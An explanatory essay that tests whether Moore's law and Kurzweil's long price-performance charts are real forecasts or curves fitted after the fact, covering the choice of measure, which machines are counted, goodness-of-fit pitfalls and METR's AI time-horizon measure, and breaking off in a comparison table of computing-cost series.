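# Do exponential trends in computing hardware predict anything, and why is software progress harder to measure?

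## What makes an exponential trend a forecast

Moore's law, the best known exponential trend in computing hardware, is the claim that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. Supercomputer speed, the energy efficiency of computing and the price of storage have also improved roughly exponentially for decades, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023). Software has no equally familiar curve. Forecasters have extended the hardware curves to predict how much computing a dollar will buy and, from that, when AI will reach some level of ability. Critics argue that the curves look regular partly because people chose which chips or machines to plot after seeing the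 results.

The dispute is easiest to see in the number of components on a chip, plotted by year. In 1965, Moore had a handful of data points and wrote that he saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years. This was a prediction, because the next decade could have proved him wrong. He later called it "a wild extrapolation", according to *The ongoing evolution of Moore’s Law*, an account by ASML, which makes chip-making equipment.

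Later the line became a target. The trade magazine Bits&Chips quotes Moore as saying that such a trend becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once people accept it. If companies set budgets and schedules to stay on a line, its accuracy reflects their effort as well as the technology, and it may no longer predict progress once they stop funding that effort.

A third, less flattering description is that people drew the trend line after the fact. Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law became popular partly because its advocates could reinterpret it freely and choose their supporting data. All three descriptions can be true, either of the same line at different dates or of different charts that share a name.

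### Growth by a constant percentage

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal period. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log x(t) = log x₀ + (log 2 / T) · t.

The right-hand side is the equation of a straight line, so exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. The slope gives the growth rate, and T is the doubling time. The same algebra covers falling costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) write the cost of a technology as p₀e^(μt), where μ is negative if the cost is falling. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year on average after 1980, so it halved every six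 to seven years.

A logarithmic axis also makes large misses look small. On a chart that spans twelve powers of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is less than 3% of the chart's height away from the true value.

The word "exponential" settles very little until somebody attaches a rate to it:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 40 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
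| 1 year | 100% | 1,024-fold | 1.1 trillion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 107 million-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | 1.05 million-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold | 10,300-fold |

Over 40 years, something that doubles every year grows about 100 million times as much as something that doubles every three years. As Tuomi puts it, a buyer on the slower path would need 100 million chips to get the transistors that the faster path puts on one. Yet each row of the table plots as a straight line, and people have called nearly all of them Moore's law. Tuomi cites a *Physics Today* article with a chart whose data doubled about every 26 months. The caption gave a fourfold increase every three years, which is a doubling every 18 months. Over 40 years, growth at those two rates would differ by a factor of about 300.

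### Five tests

Five questions help to distinguish a forecast from post-hoc selection, which is choosing the measure, data or time span after seeing which gives a smooth curve.

1. Did the forecaster fix the measure in advance? Moore began with components on the chip that was cheapest per component and moved in 1975 to the most complex chip. Others then moved to processing power, to the power of whole computers and to its price. Each of these claims might be true, but a law that can migrate between them is very hard to refute. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, a review of research on testing forecasts, advises forecasters to specify their criteria beforehand because people otherwise tend to change the criteria to suit the forecast.

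2. Was there a rule for including data? The rule has to cover dates as well as items. A memory chip holding 16 kilobits belongs in 1976 if the chart-maker goes by first availability and perhaps in 1983 if the chart-maker goes by volume shipped, in Tuomi's example. With a two-year doubling time, those seven years are worth a factor of eleven. Anyone free to slide points sideways can straighten a good many lines.

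3. Did the forecast come with a date and an error range? "Computing will keep improving" has neither. Farmer and Lafond warn that a single predicted value can even be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and planners take the number too seriously. In their model the yearly surprises accumulate, so the range has to widen the further ahead the forecast reaches.

4. Did it beat a simple rival? In 1884 a US Army sergeant named Finley predicted tornadoes and was right 98.2% of the time. Armstrong points out that "no tornado", repeated every time, would have scored 98.5%. (Finley's forecasts were still useful, since they caught 11 of the 14 tornadoes.) For a steeply rising series "no change" is too easy to beat, and a fair rival has to grow too, for instance along a straight line or by repeating the latest year's growth.

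5. Did anyone check the forecast on data that had played no part in fitting it? Waiting for the future is the cleanest way. The usual substitute is a hindcast, which forecasts from data up to some past date and compares the result with what followed. One large forecasting competition ran on withheld data, and critics objected that the events had already happened. The organiser then ran a second competition in real time and, by Armstrong's account, got similar findings.

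### Why a close fit is not enough

A trend line usually comes with an R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. A reader cannot answer any of the five questions from a high R². Analysts compute it after somebody has chosen the measure, the data and the span, and they use the same points to which they fitted the line. The calculation doesn't involve a date or a comparison with a rival.

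R² can also be high when a series has no trend. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus a random step. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* reports that fitting a straight line through a random walk with no trend gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series. Even a much higher R² doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Armstrong cites models of interest rates that fitted past data with an R² of up to 0.996 but forecast the next month less accurately than assuming no change. He also retells a story about the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1945 fitted an equation to data on alloys for turbine blades. The equation fitted the data very well and predicted that two new alloys would last several hundred hours at high temperature, but both broke in under four hours.

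Philosophers have argued for almost two centuries about why this is so, and some deny that timing matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Stuart Mill's scorn for scientists impressed by successful predictions, and John Maynard Keynes's view that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought that a hypothesis proposed before the data usually has some independent ground, and that this ground supports it, rather than the timing. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports the opposite view. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another calls all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both end up with the same list, but almost anyone would trust the second person's hundredth call more.

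Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute the difference between predicting data and fitting a curve to known data to overfitting, which happens when a curve follows accidents in the data as well as the underlying pattern. If they are right, the date of a chart matters mainly because it indicates how much freedom its maker had to fit the curve to the data. A chart made in 2020 of machines from 1950 can still be good evidence if its maker did not adjust the measure, the list of machines or the shape of the curve to suit the result.

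Forecasts of AI progress now face the same difficulty. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, or the length of software task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time. METR fitted an exponential to the leading models since 2019 and reported an R² of 0.98. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted the same data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponentially and then levels off. The sigmoid also fitted closely, and its turning point was June 2025, which had already passed. The same small set of points therefore supported both continued doubling and an approaching plateau, and Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot rule out either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* objects to such curves because the left side of an S-curve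 looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. This is a sound reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but also a reason not to treat an R² of 0.98 as evidence that no ceiling exists.

New data contradicted the simple S-curve, which the fits alone could not rule out. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed turning point, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling was under five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, measured on a larger set of tasks. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end is above that ceiling. Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, with separate curves for basic ability and for reasoning. Its projections stay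 close to METR's until about July 2026, so the February result does not count against it.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) looks back on a forecast of the same quantity. On 14 January 2026 its author, who works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecast was a little higher, with a median of 24 hours, a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By February the author thought this much too low and guessed over 100 hours. It was possible to say how wrong the January forecast looked because it had named a measure, a date and a range. But the measure did not remain usable, because in May METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is below the January median.

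### Three things called software progress

These tests need something to plot, and for software people plot at least three different things. Programs can solve a fixed task faster by using fewer operations, take less time or money to write, or do something no earlier program could. Progress of one kind doesn't necessarily bring the others. Planned Obsolescence mentions AI agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person many weeks or months. Such agents greatly reduce the time needed to write software, but that doesn't make the finished compiler any faster than one written by hand.

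Speed on a fixed task comes closest to a hardware measure, because an analyst can count operations or time the old and new programs on the same machine. Timings from different machines combine hardware and software gains. Friedman's alloy calculation took 40 hours on the largest computer in the country in 1945 and, Armstrong noted in 2001, less than a second on a desktop. That is a gain of more than 140,000-fold, but the two times alone are not enough to tell how much of it came from better programs. AI researchers apply the fixed-task idea to training. They usually define software progress as the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given capability, and they multiply that gain by the computation actually used to get what they call effective compute. A program that does something new has no earlier running time or cost to compare against, so its progress can't be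 expressed as a ratio.

Hardware has natural units that exist apart from any test. Anyone can count transistors, and a dollar or a watt means the same for an old machine as for a new one. It is harder to measure how much useful work a chip does. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088 needed about 12 clock cycles for one instruction, while later processors completed several instructions in a single cycle, so clock speed is a poor guide. Software has this problem from the start, because lines of code measure only length, a speed-up on one task may not carry over to another, and a point on an ability test has no fixed size.

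METR uses human working time as its unit for AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) stresses that, unlike the quantity tracked by Moore's law, the resulting time horizon is a statistical estimate and not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. Its reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. Unlike a doubling of transistor count, a doubling of the time horizon therefore represents a different amount of added difficulty depending on where it starts.

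## Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975 checked against the chips

Moore's first forecast gave a number and a date, so it can be checked. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (April 1965), Moore wrote that the number of components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on the chip with the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the number would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also forecast about 1,000 components in 1970, each costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

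### The cost curve and the five points

The condition about cost comes from the way factories make chips. A very simple chip costs almost as much to make and package as a slightly more complex one, so adding components at first makes each of them cheaper. But every added component also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, and the working chips have to pay for the failures. If a chip with N components costs C to make, and a fraction Y(N) of such chips work, each working component costs

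C / (N · Y(N)).

Suppose, for illustration, that the fraction of chips that work falls exponentially with the number of components N, so that Y(N) = e^(−N/M), where M is larger for a cleaner manufacturing process. The cost per component is then lowest at N = M, because a smaller chip spreads the cost of its package over too few components and a larger one is too likely to be defective. When engineers reduce defects, M rises, so the optimal chip has more components and each one costs less. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and 50 in 1965.

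Many potential customers doubted that large chips would work at all. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that only 10 to 20% of transistors came out working at the time, and critics multiplied these probabilities together. At 20% each, eight transistors on one chip would all work about once in 400,000 attempts. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that the failures were not independent, because a defect takes up space and tends to destroy neighbouring transistors together. A chip with eight transistors therefore worked about as often as a single transistor did.

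Moore drew his line through five points. The first was a single transistor from 1959, which is not a circuit, and the last was a chip with about 60 components that was still in Fairchild's laboratory. The line doubles every year, from 2⁰ = 1 component in 1959 to 2⁶ = 64 in 1965, so extending it to 1975 gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

These points showed actual devices, and Moore had not established that each was the cheapest per component in its year. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, explained that he used them because costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum-cost number of components that the most complex chip on sale could not be far past it. That is plausible, but the choice affected the forecast. His two estimates of the minimum-cost number, 10 and 50 components, are three years apart and imply a doubling every 15 or 16 months. Continued to 1975, that rate gives about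 11,000 components, a sixth of the number he published. Two rough estimates are weak evidence, though five points are not many either.

At a conference in 1964, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates (small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation) on a single wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the whole industry to make 750 million gates a year. Moore later pointed out that, if both were right, the industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year. At the time he thought Haggerty's forecast was perceptive and Knowles's ridiculous. The industry later reached Knowles's figure, and Haggerty's proved far too low. Because several executives were guessing in public, one good forecast is weaker evidence of a method than it would be if nobody else had made one.

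### The score after ten years

Moore (1975) checked his 1965 forecast in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*. His latest data point was a 16,384-bit memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores bits as small packets of charge and passes them along a row of electrodes. He divided the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let engineers pack components about 32 times more densely, for a combined factor of 640. Annual doubling required a 65,000-fold increase, which left a factor of about 100 that he credited to "device and circuit cleverness", mainly the removal of unused space between components.

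The 65,000 in this sum is Moore's forecast, not a count of the chip's components. Tuomi calls the step a "logical hat-trick". Moore had plotted the memory chip at about 32,000 components, and in 1995 he confirmed that he counted roughly two for each bit. Dividing 32,000 by 640 leaves a factor of about 50 for cleverness, not 100. Later writers compounded the error by treating the 65,000 as a measurement. Tuomi quotes a 1996 history of Moore's law which states that the chip contained almost 65,000 components.

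How well the forecast did depends on what goes into the count:

| Chip counted for 1975 | Components | Share of the forecast | Implied doubling time since 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chip Moore forecast | 65,536 | 100% | 12 months |
| 16,384-bit CCD, two components per bit | about 32,800 | 50% | 13 months |
| The same CCD, one component per bit | 16,384 | 25% | 15 months |
| Intel's 8080 processor, transistors only | 4,500 | 7% | 20 months |

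Moore used the second row. He later said there had been nine doublings, not ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). Missing by a factor of two is a very good result for a forecast of a thousandfold rise. A straight line drawn on an ordinary axis through the 1959 and 1965 counts would have predicted about 170 components for 1975, too low by a factor of almost 200.

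The CCD was a poor choice of evidence, since Intel used it in memory systems for a few months and then stopped making it. But Tuomi notes that Intel introduced a 16-kilobit DRAM, the ordinary type of computer memory, in the same year. That chip had somewhat more than 16,384 transistors and about as many capacitors, so using it instead would have given about the same component count.

Moore did not show that the CCD had the lowest cost per component in 1975. New chips rarely do, because manufacturers need time to improve the process. Based on Tuomi's shipment figures, the 16-kilobit DRAM may not have been at its cheapest until around 1983. By the 1965 article's measure, the forecast was probably too high by much more than a factor of two.

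Progress in the years between was also less regular than the line. In *Are We Really Ready for VLSI²?*, Moore (1979) pointed to a gap in his chart from 1965 to 1968, when he could hardly find a product near the limit of what factories could make. Complex logic chips needed more connecting wires than their packages could hold. They also tended to suit only one customer's machine, and Moore remembered talks about designing several hundred new types a week in batches of 10 to 100. Pocket calculators and memory chips ended the gap because both sold in large numbers. As a result, the points at the start of the line are simple logic circuits and those near the end are mostly memories. Moore had not foreseen this switch, and without it the industry might well have fallen below his line.

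### The forecast of 1975

Moore based his 1975 forecast on the causes he had listed. A CCD has almost no unused space, so he thought cleverer design could increase the number of components on a chip by at most another factor of four. Any further growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. He expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, and chips to hold several million components within ten years.

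People usually quote this forecast as "doubling every two years" and leave out that Moore expected annual doubling to continue until about 1980. He expected this because he knew that Intel was working on CCDs with 64 and 256 kilobits; "I knew too much," he wrote in 2006. Intel never sold these CCDs. They were especially sensitive to alpha particles from the packaging material, which could wipe out stored bits. The growth in components per chip slowed at once instead of around 1980.

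The delay made a large difference. Starting from 32,000 components in 1975, five years of annual doubling followed by five years at the slower rate give almost 6 million components in 1985. The slower rate from the start gives 1 million. In the mid-1980s Intel had just developed a one-megabit DRAM, which has about 2 million components by Moore's way of counting. His published forecast was therefore about three times the actual number, and the version people now remember, which uses the slower rate from the start, would have been about half of it.

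Moore's own figures implied a doubling every 21 months, since area and density had contributed a 640-fold increase over 16 years, or 9.3 doublings. He rounded cleverness's share of the growth up to half, although it was nearer 40%, and so he halved the rate, from a doubling every year to one every two years. Memory chips then went from 16 kilobits in 1975 to 64 megabits in about 1995, which is 12 doublings in 20 years, or one every 20 months. In 1995 Moore redrew the forecast as he thought he should have made it, with growth slowing immediately to the rate implied by the two remaining causes. He said openly that this was a correction, but anyone who judges the 1975 forecast by the corrected line is crediting it with information that came later.

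Another extrapolation from the same speech failed. Moore observed that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and expected them to keep growing. A colleague later calculated that wafers would be 57 inches across by 2000 if the trend continued. The wafers Moore described in 2006 were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches.

### How the measure moved

By 1979 Moore was describing his curve as an envelope that traced the most complex chips on sale, and he wrote that most new chips fell well below it. Few of the products Intel introduced in 1977 and 1978 came close to what he called the "Moore's Law" limit. One reason was that the labour needed to define and lay out a leading chip was doubling every two years and eight months, and only products with very large sales could recover the cost. Memory chips could use as many components as a factory could supply, but nobody knew how to use so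 many in most other products.

Moore's statement about the cheapest chip had become a statement about the most complex one, and later accounts read the new meaning into the 1965 article. Intel's *Moore's Law graph* describes the 1965 forecast as one about how many components could fit on a state-of-the-art chip. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* argues that the law concerns the lowest cost per component, not the maximum number of components.

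The unit also changed, because chip makers now report only transistors instead of all components. One of Fairchild's first integrated circuits had four transistors and six resistors, so it counted as ten components in 1965 but would count as four today. The change roughly halves the count for a DRAM, which pairs each transistor with a capacitor. Switching units partway through a series affects the growth rate, although a constant factor of two would not.

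### Where 18 months came from

The best-known version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore never gave for the number of components. He traced it to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. House reasoned that computer performance would double every 18 months because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster.

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Doubling every two years is half a doubling a year, and doubling every 18 months is two-thirds of a doubling a year. Speed has to make up the difference, a sixth of a doubling a year, which means doubling every six years. Tuomi argues that speed cannot explain the 18-month figure because clock speeds rose too slowly in the 1980s, about fourfold in the first decade of desktop computers. But fourfold in ten years is a doubling every five years, slightly faster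 than House needed.

The weak point of the 18-month rule for performance is its assumption that performance equals transistors multiplied by speed. Tuomi found that the number of instructions Intel's processors could carry out per second grew about tenfold in the first ten years, which means it doubled only roughly every three years. This measure is imperfect, since some instructions do more work than others, but it does not support an 18-month rule for performance in that period.

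The 18-month figure spread anyway, and people wrongly applied it to transistor counts. In April 2002 Intel's website attributed an 18-month doubling of transistors to Moore's 1965 article. The industry's technology roadmap for 2001 defined Moore's law the same way, but its near-term forecasts for processors assumed a doubling every three years. "I never said 18 months," Moore protested. That is true for components, although in a 1997 speech he expected processor performance to double every 18 to 24 months.

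Another popular version says that the price of computing power halves every 18 months. Tuomi checked this against studies that adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and made a mistake in the arithmetic. A price that falls by 32% a year stands at 0.68 of its old level after a year, and it halves after

ln 2 / −ln 0.68 = 1.8 years,

or under 22 months. Tuomi's conversions fit a different formula, ln 2 / ln 1.32, which gives 30 months. That is how long a price rising by 32% a year takes to double. The same slip runs through all the halving times in the article:

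| Prices | Yearly fall | Halving time in Tuomi | Correct halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desktop computers, 1976–89 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–94 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–99 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

Tuomi's conclusion that prices had not halved steadily every 18 months still holds after the correction, because the rates vary too much and two methods give results that differ by almost a factor of three for nearly the same years. But the error always made progress look slower than it was. By one of the estimates Tuomi used, prices in the late 1990s were falling faster than by half every 18 months.

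### Which processors to count

Tuomi's test of transistor counts, published in 2002 in the online journal *First Monday*, does not depend on this mistake. Tuomi plotted every Intel microprocessor from 1971 up to the Pentium III and Celeron families of the late 1990s, whereas most charts of Moore's law show a few well-known chips, and fitted separate exponential trends to successive periods. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared in the mid-1980s, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. These figures suggest that the trend was ending.

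Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who bases forecasts of machine intelligence on long-run computing trends, replied on his website in 2003. He counted only the best-value processor at each date and found about 13 doublings between 1974 and 2000, or one every 24 months, with no sign that the trend was ending.

Tuomi's own article has the numbers needed to check this. Intel's 8080 had 4,500 transistors in 1974 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, about 9,300 times as many. That is about 13.2 doublings in 26 years, or one in just under 24 months. Measured from Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,250 transistors in 1971, the doubling time is 24.5 months. Doubling every two years from 1971 would have given 52 million transistors in 2000, and doubling every 18 months would have given 1.5 billion.

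Both calculations are right, but they differ because they include different chips. Intel released 18 variations of the Pentium II. Each later variation with a similar number of transistors adds a point to the right of the earlier ones at about the same height, which flattens the fitted line. Much of the growth happened in jumps from one chip family to the next, and fitting a separate line to each period partly misses those jumps. If the three growth rates are joined end to end, with breaks at the releases of the 80386 in 1985 and the Pentium in 1993, they give about 9 million transistors in 1999. Intel's largest processors that year had 28 million.

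Kurzweil used a frontier series, which keeps only the best chip of each date. This is closer to the right rule for testing Moore's law. Moore wrote in 1979 that most chips fall far below his curve, so he isn't contradicted by Tuomi's finding that the average over all of Intel's models grew slowly, though that finding does contradict the common belief that processors in general doubled their transistors on a regular schedule.

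But "best value" also differs somewhat from Moore's rule. It is closer to his 1965 condition than to the maximum he used in 1975, and a newly released processor, such as the Pentium 4 in 2000, is seldom the best value per transistor. A calculation from only the first and last chips also cannot show whether growth was steady in between. Doubling every two years from 1971 would have given about two and a half times as many transistors in 1997 as the Pentium II had. If the series had ended with that chip, the calculated doubling time would have been about 27 months.

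Processors caught up with the line largely because Intel put more memory on them. In June 1998 it introduced a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later it sold a version with 19 million that ran at the same clock speed. The additional transistors were fast memory, which had previously been on separate chips or left out. Most of the Pentium 4's transistors were memory too. The extra transistors made the processors faster, but memory is much easier to pack densely than the circuits that do the calculating.

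The years after 2000 are a better test because neither Tuomi nor Kurzweil could have picked chips to fit those later results. Doubling the Pentium 4's 42 million transistors every two years gives 1.3 billion in 2010. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015), a history by a curator at the Computer History Museum, reports that Intel and AMD both had processors with more than a billion transistors that year. The two-year doubling that Moore forecast in 1975 therefore held roughly for 35 years in leading processors, although chip makers were by then planning to meet it and progress has slowed since. Moore was also right in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would grow by orders of magnitude within a decade, when many customers doubted that chips would work.

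Moore's record does not support a single law that has held since 1965. The doubling rate fell by half after ten years, and the two-year figure fits processors better than memory chips, which doubled about every 20 months. People have also extended the line with different kinds of chips, from simple logic to memories to processors. Laws ends in 2015 with an Nvidia chip that had more than nine billion transistors. Although it is a graphics chip, it lies very close to a line that starts at Intel's first microprocessor and doubles every two years.

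## A century of computing power per dollar, and which machines are counted

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It can be measured for almost any machine that calculates. Few buyers care about component counts, which also can't describe machines built before chips. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, used a chart of price-performance to argue that Moore's law is only the latest part of a trend going back to about 1900. He later told the radio programme Science Friday that he had based most of his predictions on this chart.

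### Kurzweil's chart

The 2001 version plots 49 "famous" calculators and computers by instructions per second per $1,000. They used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays (switches moved by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits. Even on a logarithmic axis, the points curve upwards instead of forming a straight line. By Kurzweil's account, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted the points with a formula that simplifies to

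log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks from 3.6 years in 1910 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

Kurzweil explained the shape with a simple model. Computers are as powerful as the knowledge W of how to build them allows, and engineers use that power to gain more knowledge. Spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially, at a rate g. Together these give

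dW/dt = c · N · W, with N = e^(gt).

The solution is an exponential inside an exponential, W₀ · exp((c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)). The essay's algebra mistakenly gives an exponent that grows as the square of time. The result depends on the assumption that progress speeds up in full proportion to knowledge. If research gets harder, so that √W replaces W in the equation, computing power settles into ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate of 2g.

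Kurzweil's newer chart, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), covers only programmable computers, from 1939 to 2023, and he now calls the line "roughly straight". In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he put the first machine at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and a recent Google computer at 130 billion. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or about one every 19 months.

The 2001 formula gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023, about 80 times more than the Google computer's 1.3 × 10¹⁴. *Halfway to the Singularity* also puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude. Inflation explains a little of it, since a dollar bought less in 2023 than in 2001, but growth was also slower than forecast. Kurzweil reports an 11,200-fold gain, adjusted for inflation, since his 2005 book, while the formula implies about 220,000-fold. The actual doubling time was about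 16 months, compared with the one year he had reported for the period around 2000. Hardware fell short even though, from 2000 onwards, the forecast counted neural-network calculations, which he assumed to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, has extended the older version of the chart several times. His 2024 update spans 128 years and a 10²¹-fold gain, or a doubling every 22 months on average. The last point, for 2026, is a projection of how a chip from the start-up Mythic would perform if it were made with a newer process. It shows what Jurvetson expected, so it isn't evidence that the trend continued.

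The long chart has one advantage over Moore's. Chip makers knew about Moore's line and planned to meet it. Kurzweil points out in the TED talk that nobody was aware of his trend for its first 40 years, so the people who built relay and vacuum-tube computers cannot have been aiming at it.

### What a frontier series leaves out

Kurzweil has changed how he chooses machines. In 2001 he chose famous ones, though fame is a poor guide to value for money. The 2024 chart shows the "best achieved" price-performance, and in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity* he describes choosing "the leading computer of that year". This makes the chart a frontier series, like his count of Intel's best-value processors.

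Suppose three computers are on sale in one year and three others ten years later, with these speeds per dollar:

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Year 10 | 3,200 | 400 | 50 | 400 |
| Growth | 32-fold | 8-fold | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| Doubling time | 2 years | 3.3 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

A frontier series gives a doubling every two years. A trend line through all six machines on a logarithmic axis follows the geometric mean and gives 3.3 years. Both are correct. The frontier is useful to a buyer who can choose any machine and wants the most computation, while an economist studying what businesses bought needs the average, preferably weighted by sales.

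The average can also rise faster than the frontier, as happens when the gap between the best and worst machines narrows. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, noticed that the machines of the 1990s differed less in computing power per dollar than earlier ones, probably because competition drove out the weak ones faster. AI chips are a recent example, according to data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Google's TPU v6e was the best chip for the money in late 2024 and still was at the end of 2025. Over the same five quarters, the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 2.2-fold, as buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its newer Blackwell chips.

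If a frontier series counts only machines that beat the previous record, its line can never fall, however badly most machines do. Pricing errors also tend to bias the series upward, because a machine whose recorded price is too low is more likely to look like the best of its year. Jurvetson acknowledges that thousands of machines lie below his line, including everything Intel made in the preceding 15 years.

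### Two disputed points

Tuomi also found problems in the data behind Kurzweil's chart. The chart placed a machine designed by the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage about half a century too late, and its price for the IBM 7090, an early transistor mainframe, was doubtful. Kurzweil replied that removing both points barely changed the trend.

He was almost certainly right about the average slope. If 49 points are spread evenly over a century and the first is wrong by a factor of ten, deleting it changes the slope of a fitted straight line by only about 1%. But the Babbage point raises questions about both its date and which machines should be included. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, notes that nobody built either of Babbage's machines during his lifetime, so neither had a real price or a measured speed. The claim that growth has accelerated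 since 1900 also depends much more on the early machines than the average slope does. Deleting two points from Kurzweil's list cannot show whether the remaining early machines are representative, so a better test is to compare it with other people's lists.

### Other long series

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He included every device for which he could find basic price and performance data, whether or not it was good value. His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. He used addition times for the early machines, a formula that includes memory and input speed for those built between the Second World War and about 1975, and standard benchmark programs after that. Errors could build up when these measures were linked, so a colleague checked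 the result by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. In this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion times in the linked index.

Nordhaus found that the real price of computing fell by only 0.6% a year before the Second World War, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero, and then fell very fast after a break that he dated to 1944. Moravec, using data on 150 machines, reported a thousandfold gain over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, or a doubling every four years. Kurzweil reported a doubling every three years. The estimates differ partly because Kurzweil divided speed by the price of the machine, while Nordhaus included operating costs, such as the wages of the clerk who ran an adding machine. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with a machine worked six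 times as fast as one without. If the clerk's wage stayed the same, even a free machine could reduce the cost of a sum by no more than a factor of six. The early data are also poor, and Nordhaus considered them reasonably reliable for only 12 of his 32 technologies from before 1940.

After the war the series agree much better. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several of them, including a 2008 series by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in instructions per second per dollar and every 7.7 years in floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. The series share sources, as AI Impacts points out, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. An earlier study by Nordhaus took much of its data from Moravec, and his 2007 study used, among other sources, a list of processors by John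 McCallum that Sandberg and Bostrom also used.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, continued the work for 2000 to 2022. They matched benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, with their prices. Their percentages are easy to misread because they are in base-10 logarithms. The "19.5" for 2000 to 2005 means that performance per dollar grew by about 57% a year. The table gives all rates as doubling times.

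| Series | Machines included | Period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 49 famous machines | 1910–50 | 3 years |
| | | 1950–66 | 2 years |
| | | about 2000 | 1 year |
| Moravec | 150 computers | 1900–40 | 4 years |
| | | 1940–80 | 2 years |
| Nordhaus | All with usable data | before 1945 | no clear growth |
| | | 1945–80 | 1.9 years |
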